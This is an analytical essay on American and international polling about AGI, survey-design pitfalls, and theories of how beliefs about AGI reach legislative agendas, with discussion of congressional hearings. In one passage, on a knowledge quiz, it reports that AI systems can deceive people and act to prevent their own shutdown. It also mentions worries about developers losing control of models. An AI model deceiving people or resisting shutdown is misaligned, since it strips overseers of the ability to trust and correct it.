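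In July 2026, 33% of Americans said AI was better at thinking than the average person, and another 25% said the two were about equal. Together, 58% thought AI at least matched the average person at thinking. That is fairly close to a majority believing in AGI as many people would understand it, although respondents didn't have to use the term. But thinking is only one comparison, and AGI is supposed to cover a broad range of tasks. On creativity, more people favoured humans than AI.

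The four-point lead over the average person may also be due to sampling error. The poll's margin of error is about 4 points for a single percentage, but roughly 6 points for the gap between two percentages. Americans are about evenly divided on whether AI is smarter than the average person, and these figures don't show that most think it is.

Some of the other answers are hard to read as judgements of AI. AI led Democrats by 13 points and Republicans by 15, much wider margins than its lead over the average person, because supporters of each party were keen to say that AI was smarter than the other side. People also hardly distinguished between the average person and the average professor. AI led the average toddler by 45 points. Since the two shares can't add up to more than 100%, at most about 73% of respondents said that AI thinks better than a toddler, and more than a quarter did not.

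Few of those people can have believed that a toddler would beat a chatbot in a law exam, but some may believe that machines don't think at all, however good their answers are. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding from a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults. Most thought an AI would need subjective experience, the capacity to perceive and feel, to work as a therapist or a judge or to write complex books. Most AI researchers did not think any of the listed abilities required it. Voters who think human-level work requires feelings may not conclude from a higher test score that AGI has arrived.

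In 2025, Elon University asked people who use large language models to compare the models' intelligence with their own, and 49% thought the models were smarter than themselves. Only 52% of American adults used language models, so the users who thought this made up about 25% of all adults, not half.

The national figure could be anywhere from 25% to 73%, depending on how many non-users hold the belief. It is probably below 49%, because non-users seem less likely than users to hold it. For every type of reasoning in its poll, YouGov found that people who use AI a lot were more likely than others to rate it above humans.

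### How the question changes the answer

People who have never thought about AGI can still answer survey questions about it. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis checked for this in another part of their 2023 survey by including three invented items, "Talos Systems", "Amari" and a "singular classifier", when they asked which AI companies and terms people had heard of. Anyone who claims to have heard of Talos Systems is guessing, misremembering or trying to be agreeable. The same check would be useful in polls about claims that AGI has arrived. If a tenth of respondents say they have heard that an invented company has reached AGI, a similar share of those who say the same about OpenAI may be guessing too.

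The 2023 AGI question began "If you had to guess" and had no "not sure" option. The 2024 question on sentience had one, and 38% of people chose it. Many of those who guessed a date for AGI would presumably have chosen "not sure" if they could. Their guesses may be honest, but a legislator shouldn't treat them as firm expectations.

Another problem is that the two-year median leaves out people who think AGI will never come. Suppose a fifth of the sample had answered "never" and were ranked after everyone who gave a number. The median for the whole sample would then be the 62.5th percentile of the numerical answers instead of the 50th, and could be a good deal later than two years.

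Dreksler and colleagues found signs of a similar effect in forecasts of AI that has subjective experience. They gave some people a year and asked how likely such AI would be by then, and gave others a probability and asked for the year. The public's median answer to the first version was a 60% chance by 2100. In the second, the median year for a 90% chance was 2075. So people appeared much more confident about an earlier date when they had to name the year. The researchers note that people given this version could not answer "never", which may have made their forecasts earlier. However, after both kinds of answer were converted to a common form, a test on the median forecasts found no significant difference between the two versions.

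Giving respondents a definition helps with some of these problems but can introduce another. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, asked about "Expert-level AI" instead of AGI. It defined the term for respondents as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and gave seven examples, such as diagnosing illness as well as specialist doctors do. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, but the definition is fair and much better than none.

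Respondents then read that several companies, including Google and OpenAI, were "actively working to develop" Expert-level AI, which implied that it did not yet exist. Later they had to say when it would be developed, and "Already exists" was one option. A pollster who wanted to find out how many people think AGI has arrived would have to define it without hinting at whether it exists.

Poll results also depend heavily on where the pollster finds respondents. In 2024 the Sentience Institute gave the AIMS questions to 1,099 people from its usual panels and to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website that academics often use to recruit participants. Both samples were meant to represent the country, but their answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions. On Prolific, 11% thought sentient AI already existed, compared with 17% in the usual sample, and 57% wanted to ban its development, compared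 with 66%. The Prolific sample was more educated and had more experience of AI. But Pauketat and colleagues found that such differences did not reliably explain the gap in answers, so a pollster could not count on reweighting to remove it.

This complicates one of the few comparisons of public belief about AGI over time. Jason Jones and Steven Skiena of Stony Brook University asked nearly 500 Americans in March 2021, and a similar number in April 2023, whether it was possible to build a computer system able to perform any intellectual task a human can. *What does the American public really think of AI?* (2024) reports that belief rose significantly. Google closed the service Jones and Skiena used in 2021, so they recruited the second sample on Prolific. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is the obvious explanation for the increase, but some of it may have come from asking people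 who knew more about AI.

### Can a poll catch beliefs that are out of date?

By November 2026 AI had produced mathematics that the best human mathematicians had not managed, including the results on prime numbers and fluid flow that OpenAI announced in September. On November 21 YouGov asked Americans, in the future tense, whether AI will be able to solve math problems "that the best human mathematicians can't" (*Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems*, 2026).

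The wording of a poll like this makes it a poor way to find out whether public belief lags behind capability. People who answer no have probably missed the news or don't accept it. But a yes could come from someone who has read about the proofs in September or from someone who knows nothing of them and expects such a thing by 2040, so even 90% answering yes would not show that the public had kept up. The future tense also suggests that AI has not done this yet.

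Pollsters can fix this by offering "it already has" as an answer. Pauketat and colleagues did something similar in 2023, when they repeated a YouGov question on how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people. Respondents could choose "It already is more intelligent than people". But the summary figure for that question combines the people who chose this answer with those who answered "somewhat likely" or "very likely", so it doesn't separate beliefs about the present from forecasts.

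The quiz in the Bryson Gillette survey is better evidence that public belief lags behind what AI can do. Respondents said whether AI already had each of 16 abilities or when it would. Only 24% got at least 12 right. Many knew that AI could recommend films and translate correctly, but just under half knew it could deceive people, and fewer knew it could act to prevent its own shutdown. So in the autumn of 2025 the public was furthest behind on some of the abilities that worry safety researchers most.

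A quiz like that goes out of date quickly. One of the correct answers in 2025 was that AI could not run a successful company. An AI in charge of a San Francisco shop lost $62,000, which suggests that this answer stayed correct for a while, but pollsters who repeat the quiz will have to keep checking that its answers are still right.

### Does belief change what people want?

Survey experiments try to change what people believe about AI while the AI stays the same. They show different information to randomly assigned groups, so any later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance can be attributed to the information.

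Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three experiments in PNAS in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout the experiments, people worried more about these immediate harms than about catastrophe.

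This is good evidence that stories about AI can change what people fear, and it goes against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from existing problems. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because someone may believe a headline that AI could end humanity without believing that any current system matches humans. People who become more worried also don't necessarily want different laws.

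Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did ask about law. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. The proposals differed at random in three ways: whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This is called a conjoint experiment. The random variation lets the researchers work out how much each feature adds to a proposal's chance of being chosen.

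Putting safety first made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to win (roughly 56% against 44%). People also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but these effects were about a quarter as large. The preference for safety held for AI at work, in policing and in war. It was statistically significant in every country except China, where the result leaned the same way. People with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than others, which may matter if legislators mostly hear from people like them.

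Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who thought AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. This is a correlation, so like the RAND exercises, it doesn't prove that belief changes policy preferences. The study randomly assigned the proposals people saw, which makes the 12-point effect causal, but it didn't randomly assign people's views of AI.

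### Same belief, different demands

Several other studies suggest that people's beliefs about how capable AI is have little to do with what they want done about it. Jones and Skiena also asked whether anyone should build AGI. Respondents were weakly in favour in both years, with no significant change, even though more of them believed in the second year that AGI was possible. They became more strongly opposed to giving AGI the same rights as humans, perhaps because the question seemed idle until people thought such machines might exist. The change of panel makes all these comparisons uncertain, but the rise in belief did not bring an obvious demand to stop building AGI.

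Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, alongside the 825 members of the public. The two groups' median forecasts of when AI would have subjective experience did not differ significantly. Yet 66% of the public agreed that governments should regulate such AI immediately, while 41% of the researchers agreed and 40% disagreed. The similar forecasts cannot explain this difference, so it must come from something else, such as how dangerous they think the technology is or how much they trust governments to regulate it.

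Party differences in the United States also suggest that believing in powerful AI isn't enough to make people worry about it. In July 2026, YouGov found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say AI thought better than most of the public figures in the poll, and more likely to expect AI to benefit society. Two months later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

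In Public First's 2025 survey, Americans said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. They supported a wide range of AI policies in the abstract, but were less enthusiastic than before about putting specific policies into effect right away. Many also doubted whether slowing AI was possible, or worth doing if it let China take the lead. If these people heard that AGI had arrived, they might be as likely to give up on regulation as to demand it.

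### Expert-level or superhuman

The name for advanced AI might matter as much as beliefs about it. Bryson Gillette asked adults about "Expert-level AI", then described "Superhuman AI", in effect superintelligence, and asked similar questions. For Expert-level AI, 56% thought that companies should never develop it, or should do so only after confirming that it was controllable and safe. The share was 64% for Superhuman AI.

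The eight-point difference can't be attributed to the word "superhuman" alone, because other parts of the survey could also have made people more cautious. The same people answered both sets of questions, so they had already thought about the risks when they reached the second set. The descriptions also differed in more than the level of skill. For Expert-level AI, respondents read that critics warned of "significant risks", and for Superhuman AI they read of "extreme risks". They also read that many researchers thought the step from one to the other might take only months or weeks.

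Several statements in the main AIMS survey concern "sentient" AIs. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis removed that word for the 2023 supplement, partly to see what difference it made. But the main survey was largely about morality and the supplement was largely about safety, so any difference in answers could also reflect the surrounding questions.

In a cleaner test, everyone would read the same description of an AI system. A randomly chosen half would also read that engineers call it artificial general intelligence, and the other half that engineers call it superintelligence. Both groups would then answer the same question about regulation, so any systematic difference between their answers would come from the label. Without such a test, it is hard to say how much using a different term would have changed the results of a poll on "superintelligence".

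The public may not distinguish much between the terms. Across the AIMS surveys, people expected sentient AI, human-like AI, general intelligence and superintelligence all to appear within two to five years. People were mostly guessing about terms that nobody had defined, and the terms may all have sounded like "very advanced AI". This is a simpler explanation than a definite theory about how fast machines can improve themselves, though someone who thinks that AGI and superintelligence are only a few years apart may well have one.

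### Why worry and support for regulation go together

People's views on AI policy are related much more consistently to how risky they think AI is than to how capable they think it is. In the seven countries they studied, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as high-risk were more likely to say it needed regulation, even after controlling for age, education, income, ideology and trust in government. People who knew more about AI were also more supportive of regulation, but political ideology made no difference.

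The Bryson Gillette results have a similar pattern, except that tested knowledge and self-described knowledge predict opposite views of regulation. Among people who did well on the quiz about AI's abilities, 79% thought that the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop Superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who did badly. The high scorers also wanted stronger regulation. But support for unrestricted development was unusually high among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert (46%) and among people who work in AI (52%).

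High scorers on the quiz were also more likely than low scorers to accept most of the arguments in favour of advanced AI. For instance, 91% of them thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop Expert-level AI, compared with 68% of low scorers. This may be partly because well-informed people are more willing to give an opinion, and so agree more often with arguments on both sides.

There is a mathematical reason why no survey of this kind can show on its own that worry causes support for regulation. Let B mean that a person believes AI is dangerous, and S that the person supports regulating it. The share of people for whom both are true is

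P(B and S) = P(B) × P(S given B) = P(S) × P(B given S)

The first product suggests that people form a belief about danger and then use it to decide about regulation. The second suggests that they decide about regulation first and then pick up beliefs that fit. For example, someone who dislikes large technology companies might want to regulate them whatever they sold, and find reports of dangerous AI easy to accept. The two products give the same number, so the survey answers fit both explanations equally well. The answers would also fit a third explanation, in which something else, such as watching a lot of news, produces both the worry and the support.

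In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) fitted a Bayesian network to data from a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect variables that depend on each other, and a computer can search for the diagram that best fits the data. In their network, people's support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on their politics and on whether they thought the European Union's proposed AI law was adequate.

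But Cremaschi and colleagues ruled out some of the network's arrows in advance, so that politics could influence perceptions of AI but not the reverse. That assumption is sensible, since few Germans can have chosen their party in 2023 because of AI, but it means that a network built this way can't show whether fear of AI has begun to change how people vote. The importance of politics in this study also differs from what Lundgren and Tallberg found two and a half years later, when left–right ideology did not predict support for regulation. This may be because the first study measured voting intention and the second measured ideology.

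Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis found in their 2023 data that people who thought language models had more of a mind were less cautious about AI and felt less threatened by it. They suggest that feeling threatened might stop people from seeing a mind in AI, or that seeing a mind in AI might make it less threatening, and they call for experiments to find out which.

### An experiment on the belief that AGI has arrived

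The most direct test would randomise who reads a claim that AGI has arrived. All participants would read the same true account of what Astra can do. Half would also read that the president of OpenAI believes the company has reached AGI, so only the label would change, as with Huang's post.

The researchers would have to measure two things afterwards, whether people believe that AGI has arrived and what they want the government to do. Few readers will change their minds because of one sentence, and a small effect on policy views might only mean that the sentence persuaded hardly anybody. To allow for this, one can divide the change in support by the change in belief:

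effect of belief = (S₁ − S₀) ÷ (B₁ − B₀)

Here S is the share who support a policy, B is the share who believe AGI has arrived, and 1 and 0 mark the groups with and without the extra sentence. Suppose, for illustration, that the sentence raises belief from 30% to 40% and support for a strict licensing law from 60% to 63%. The effect of belief is then 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3. This means support rose by 30 percentage points among the people the sentence persuaded, compared with 3 points overall.

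The calculation assumes that the sentence affects support only through belief. That assumption could easily fail. A reader might disbelieve the claim and still want tougher rules because the boast was irritating. The experiment would also need about 4,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 60% to 63%. In total, that is more than seven times as many people as in YouGov's July poll.

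Some AI policies already have so much public support that belief in AGI could add little. In the autumn of 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Even if everyone came to believe that AGI had arrived, support for these standards could rise by at most 14 points. There is more room for that belief to change how much people care about the standards and whether they would accept slower or more expensive AI to get them.

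## How does a belief about AGI reach a legislature's agenda?

*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which draws on the Sentience Institute's surveys, argues that if people expect AGI within five years, policymakers should expect more public support for AI legislation in the near future. Several steps have to succeed for that support to produce a law. Someone makes a claim about AGI, the media report it, people come to believe it, the issue gains salience (it starts to matter to them more than other issues do), politicians notice, and a bill or an order follows.

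If each of the five steps after the claim has an 80% chance of happening once the previous step has happened, the claim has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of ending in policy. If each step has a 60% chance, the overall chance is about 8%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a claim that everyone has heard can easily have no effect on the law.

A claim about AGI can also reach legislators through executives' testimony before Congress or through the news, even if no voter believes it. Much of the evidence about AGI and Congress concerns these channels.

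### Who gains from a claim about AGI?

Chip sellers gain when customers think more chips will make AI more intelligent. TechSpot's headline tied Huang's declaration to his sales, and TechSpot reported that he also stresses the need for more computing power. He needs to stress this because customers who thought AGI was finished might stop buying chips.

A laboratory that is raising money does best if investors think AGI is near, because those who think it is thirty years away will invest elsewhere, and those who think it has already arrived will expect profits.

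Safety campaigners also gain from the belief that AGI is near, as long as people think AGI is dangerous. Donors and legislators will make time for a danger expected in two years that they would ignore if it were expected in fifty. But campaigners lose credibility if the two years pass without incident, and they lose more if people decide that AGI has arrived and life has gone on as before.

Sceptics have interests too. A well-known critic of AI companies gets invitations by saying that AGI is far off, and researchers who study bias or surveillance compete for grants and committee time with those who study extinction risk.

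Officials who oppose regulation can use almost any belief about AGI to support their position. If AGI is far off, they can argue that there is nothing to regulate yet, and if it is near, that rules might let China get there first. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger thezvi mocks a session at which Senator Ted Cruz offered a choice between America's "history of entrepreneurial freedom" and Europe's "command and control policies". Legislators in both parties use the China argument to support quite different policies, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026). Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, complained that the phrase had become commonplace and asked, "what strategies do we have?"

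The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that the promise of AGI protects those companies' position, because they say AGI needs ever more data and computing power, which only a handful of them can afford. The promise also serves as an excuse for the harm done in pursuing AGI. For example, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has dismissed the climate impact of data centres on the grounds that people won't coordinate to solve climate change anyway. Governments also get an excuse to "sit on their hands" about the AI that already affects people, as though no one were directing the race to AGI. AI Now thinks that warnings of extinction have much the same effect, because they too portray AI as all-powerful. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* borrows the phrase "wishful worries" for imagined threats that draw attention away from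 current problems.

AI Now's argument about money is convincing. Its argument about distraction has less support, since experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe didn't make people worry less about immediate harms. But AI Now is mostly concerned with governments, and legislative committees have limited time, so AGI may still displace other issues there. A bigger problem is that AI Now blames AGI talk both for governments' failure to act and for their aggressive export controls. Both could be true, but an argument that fits inaction and action equally well is hard to test. AI Now also described the models of 2025 as shallow, which now looks wrong.

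The obvious reply is that an interested speaker can still be right. An umbrella seller who says it will rain is sometimes correct. What the seller's interest changes is how much a listener should learn from the forecast, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Let A mean that AGI has arrived and C that somebody claims it has. Then

P(A given C) = P(C given A) × P(A) ÷ P(C)

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI has arrived, and a chip seller announces that it has. If the seller would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the legislator should raise the estimate to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%. If the announcement came instead from an independent tester who would make it 90% of the time when it was true but only 10% of the time when it was false, the estimate should rise to about 69%. An announcement from someone who would make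 it whether or not AGI had arrived should leave the estimate at 20%, and so should a denial from a sceptic who would deny it either way.

### How promises turn into commitments

The sociologists Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises about a technology matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody can yet show that it is useful and investors have to keep paying. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, treat expectations as both a forecast and a cause of technical work, since they attract money and give scattered people a common goal.

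In the 1990s, Harro van Lente, who later reviewed the field in *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, described how a promise becomes a requirement. Engineers say that something is possible. If funders accept this, they put it on their agenda and pay for it, and the engineers then have to deliver. Rivals start work on it too because they don't want to miss out. In the case of AGI, a laboratory promises it, investors pay for data centres, and a state approves the power lines. By then the state has jobs and tax revenue at stake, so even a governor who never believed in AGI has a reason to help the laboratory. Policies that rest on such promises will therefore probably outlast the belief that started them.

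In his work on missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed that the engineers who built the systems knew their weaknesses, while supporters of the programme who were slightly less involved were the most certain that it worked. Legislators who favour AI are in much the same position as those supporters.

The Expectations Network's *About the network* warns that early hype is often "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes". That is a fair generalisation about new technologies, but it can't show that a particular promise is empty.

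### From a claim to a belief

Editors can then keep a claim from shaping public belief by ignoring it or by reporting it alongside the doubts, as TechSpot did with Huang's. Even a claim reported without comment may mean little to people who have no settled idea of what AGI is, as the surveys in the previous section suggest.

Sometimes a belief spreads much faster than the evidence for it. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein called this an availability cascade in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Each time someone repeats a claim, examples become easier to think of, so the claim seems more plausible and more people repeat it. Some people join in because they take other people's agreement as evidence, and others because they don't want to look foolish or heartless. Campaigners who understand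 this can start a cascade on purpose.

In a simple model, legislators take turns saying whether AGI has arrived. Each has a private hunch that is right 70% of the time, hears the earlier speakers, and follows their own hunch in a tie. If the first two say yes, a third whose hunch is no should also say yes, because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone after that should say yes too, whatever their own hunch, so their statements add no information. If AGI has not arrived, there is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two are both wrong, in which case everyone after them will be wrong too.

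Applied to AGI, the theory predicts that belief will rise rapidly after a vivid story and that people will sound more certain in public than they are in private. It also predicts that the belief will be fragile, because most believers have only copied others. Good public evidence would normally stop a mistaken cascade, but AGI has no generally accepted test, so it is hard to see what that evidence would be. A cascade can also spread disbelief. Goertzel says that people who talked about thinking machines in the 1990s seemed like nutcases, which made agreeing with them bad for one's reputation.

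Americans were far from a full cascade in July 2026, when YouGov found them about evenly divided on whether AI was smarter than the average person.

People can also believe that AGI has arrived without it becoming a salient issue for them. Someone may be quite sure of it and still vote based on grocery prices. Pollsters often measure salience by asking people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. This is a much harder test than asking whether they are concerned about AI, because people can say yes to that without having thought about AI all year.

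### From salience to the agenda

The policy agenda is the short list of problems that a government is giving serious attention at a given time. John Kingdon studied how issues get onto it through 247 interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy, and published the results in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three streams that flow more or less independently of each other:

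- The problem stream contains the conditions that officials have come to see as problems, usually because of a statistic, a disaster or complaints about an existing programme.
- The policy stream contains proposals that specialists have been drafting and revising, often for years. The ones that survive are workable and fit the values of the people who must approve them.
- The politics stream contains the national mood, pressure from organised groups, and changes of government.

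An issue has its best chance when somebody joins all three. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They keep a favourite proposal ready and wait for a "policy window", a brief period when a new problem or a political change makes officials receptive.

An announcement that AGI has arrived is a rather weak event for the problem stream, because it has no victims and no agreed date. The breach of Hugging Face was a stronger event. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that lawmakers were floating proposals that September, after several cyber incidents and amid worries that developers were losing control of their models. Neither the worries nor the proposals required anyone to believe that AGI had arrived.

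Kingdon's model also implies that if a law follows an arrival claim, most of its text should be older than the claim, because the entrepreneur had it ready. A historian can check this by comparing drafts. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), for instance, reports that Senator Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence on the day OpenAI released Astra. That was too soon for the claim to have inspired the bill.

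In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why policy stays much the same for years and then changes abruptly. They argue that a small group of specialists usually controls an issue, helped by a favourable public image of it. Congress can attend to only a few issues at once, so it leaves the specialists alone and policy changes in small steps. If the image changes, outsiders take an interest and opponents take the issue to a friendlier committee, agency or court, which brings in more outsiders. These changes reinforce each other until a new group takes control. Baumgartner and Jones found this pattern in nuclear power, which Americans first saw as clean progress and later as a danger.

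AGI's image matters because people could take the same announcement as good news or bad. Baumgartner and Jones found that waves of enthusiasm tend to create agencies and subsidies that help an industry, while waves of criticism tend to break up the arrangements that protect it. If people hear "AGI has arrived" as a triumph, one would expect the industry to get money and permits. If they hear it as an alarm, one would expect new committees to claim the subject and stricter rules to follow. One would also expect legislatures to react little to several large advances and then very strongly to a modest one. The theory's weakness is that it doesn't predict which advance will set off the change, so years of inaction fit it as well as a burst of laws.

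Discussion of AGI has already moved between committees to some extent. One of the liveliest exchanges took place in June 2025 in the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which treats technology mainly as a matter of rivalry with China.

### The thermostat

Christopher Wlezien's model describes what happens once policy begins to change. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), he compared voters to a device that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. The basic equation is

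R = P* − P

P* is the amount of policy people want, P is the amount they have, and R is how much more they want. When R is negative, they want less. Wlezien tested this on American opinion about government spending and found, for example, that support for more defence spending fell after defence spending rose.

Suppose one could measure the strictness of AI law on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Situation | Wanted (P*) | Actual (P) | Demand for more (R) |
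|---|---|---|---|
| Before the arrival claim | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| People come to believe that AGI has arrived | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Congress passes a strict law | 70 | 65 | 5 |
| The belief fades but the law remains | 60 | 65 | −5 |

In the last row people want looser rules, although still much stricter ones than they had at the start. A politician who saw only R might conclude that the public had turned against regulating AI. Most polls measure something like R, including AP-NORC's question about whether AI is developing too fast.

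If politicians respond to R, policy moves towards what people want. Suppose they close a quarter of the gap each year. In the first year, the law becomes 5 points stricter if R is 20 and 7.5 points stricter if R is 30, so the belief that AGI has arrived adds 2.5 points. This effect is modest, and it depends on the invented assumption that the belief makes people want stricter rules. Some of Public First's respondents doubted that anyone could slow AI, and people like them might want less regulation if they heard that AGI was here.

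The thermostat model also requires voters to know how strict AI law is. Few do, so they may go on asking for more after a law has passed. A law written for weak models may also protect people less against strong ones. If better AI reduced the effective strictness of the same law from 40 to 30, R would rise from 20 to 30, as it does in the second row. A pollster couldn't tell from R alone whether people had changed their beliefs about AGI or had correctly noticed that the old law was no longer enough.

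### Does the public lead?

In both Kingdon's account of the national mood and Wlezien's thermostat model, the public has some influence over politicians, and there is respectable evidence that it does. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared changes in American opinion with changes in policy between 1935 and 1979. When both changed, they moved in the same direction 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But this agreement doesn't show whether the public or politicians changed their minds first, and politicians may have helped to form the opinions they later followed.

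John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people form most opinions by picking up messages from politicians, experts and journalists, and rejecting those that clash with their loyalties if they know enough to notice the clash. They then answer a pollster with whatever comes to mind. The people who follow politics most closely are the most likely to share leaders' views when leaders agree, and the most sharply divided when leaders split by party.

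Congress has divided over AI. NOTUS collected material on 256 members and classed nearly 70% of the Republicans as generally positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats as generally critical. Seth Magaziner, a Democratic congressman from Rhode Island, recalls that the parties worked together on AI in 2023 and blames President Trump's later hands-off approach for ending that cooperation. Zaller's theory would predict a similar split among voters, widest among those who follow politics closely. In a September 2026 poll, Democratic voters were much more likely than Republican voters to call the risks of AI very serious, but one poll can't show whether that gap opened before or after the one in Congress. On data centres, Republican voters have clearly not followed their representatives. NOTUS reports that voters of both parties mostly oppose data centres near their homes, while many Republicans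 in Congress are keen to get them built.

Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) used surveys that interviewed the same people several times to test whether voters choose politicians for their policies or adopt the policies of politicians they already support. Lenz found that when an issue became prominent, people rarely moved towards the candidate who shared their existing view. More often, they learned what their preferred candidate thought and adopted it. They did judge politicians on performance, especially on the economy. By analogy, voters might take their view of whether AGI has arrived from a president they like, but judge the same president harshly after an AI system shuts down a hospital.

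Even if the public forms its own view, some people have more influence on policy than others. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s. When one in five affluent Americans favoured a change, the government adopted it about 18% of the time, and when four in five did, about 45% of the time. After accounting for the preferences of the affluent and of interest groups, they found that the preferences of average citizens made almost no difference. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich agree on about nine proposals in ten, so ordinary people usually get what they want. The two groups may disagree about AI, however. In the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, people with high incomes had a weaker preference for putting safety first. If Gilens is right about influence, American AI law will probably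 be somewhat more permissive than the average voter would like, whatever that voter believes about AGI.

Campaign money may explain why some legislators hesitate to sound hostile to the AI industry. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that AI interests were putting "a tremendous amount of money" into the 2026 elections. That doesn't show that any legislator changed a vote.

Politicians who want to follow public opinion have to know what it is. Broockman and Skovron suspected that state legislators overestimated conservative opinion partly because Republican citizens contacted them more often. Nobody seems to have asked legislators to estimate how many of their constituents believe AGI has arrived. If contact shapes these estimates too, a legislator who hears mostly from AI companies and safety campaigners could greatly overestimate how much voters talk about AGI.

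### What legislators say about AGI

Legislators have often heard about AGI from the people who build it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach overstates the technology industry's share of the witnesses by calling it "overwhelming
ly" represented, since Leach counts ten industry representatives, which is about half of the 21 witnesses, or five-eighths of the sixteen participants mentioned elsewhere in the paper.

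Leach's best evidence is that the witnesses' caveats disappeared between hearings. At the first hearing, Sam Altman hoped that AI would one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's caveat. The caveat was probably the most informative part of what Altman said, because it went against his commercial interest.

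Leach's claim that senators took their other ideas from industry is weaker, because some of the senators quoted spoke before the industry figures they supposedly echoed. An Nvidia executive said at the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Leach cites Senator Cory Booker's use of the same image as an echo, but Booker used it at the first hearing. He may have got it from an industry source earlier, or it may just be a common figure of speech.

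Blumenthal's case also shows how belief can fail to produce a bill. He thought superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away", but said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." In Kingdon's terms, he saw a problem but no workable proposal.

By 2024 some policymakers wanted a definition of AGI. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) includes an American recommendation that congressional committees "better define AGI in consultation with experts". At the June 2025 congressional hearing on China, members used the term freely. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Raja Krishnamoorthi announcing an AGI Safety Act, Jill Tokuda asking about an "independent AGI or ASI [artificial superintelligence] actor", and Dusty Johnson saying that what they had heard had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. The newsletter's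 author was hopeful, but recalled a similar mood in spring 2023 and noted that Congress now seemed ready to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

One hearing attracts the members who care most. *What Washington says about AGI* covered all of Congress, using one AI model to search for every member's public statements and a second to score how seriously they took AGI. About 20 members, roughly 4% of Congress, scored highly. The search found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members. Taking AGI seriously had no obvious connection with ideology, although most of those who worried most about human extinction were Democrats.

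This is the closest thing to a census of Congress on AGI, but it is rough. The author warns that the scores are noisy and that the code was put together quickly. The bar for listing a member is also low. Of the 21 members named, only four use the term "artificial general intelligence" or its initials in the quotations printed for them. Eric Burlison of Missouri is listed for saying that AI would probably be one of the century's most consequential technologies, which many people who think AGI is a fantasy would accept. The list may also miss members who take AGI seriously but say nothing about it in public.

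Members do care how their positions are described. When NOTUS asked them to check its labels, anxious staff called to say that "critical" oversimplified their boss's position, and about a dozen Democrats ended up in other categories. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to "very positive". This seems to be the reputational pressure Kuran and Sunstein describe, but here it pushes Democrats away from sounding alarmed.

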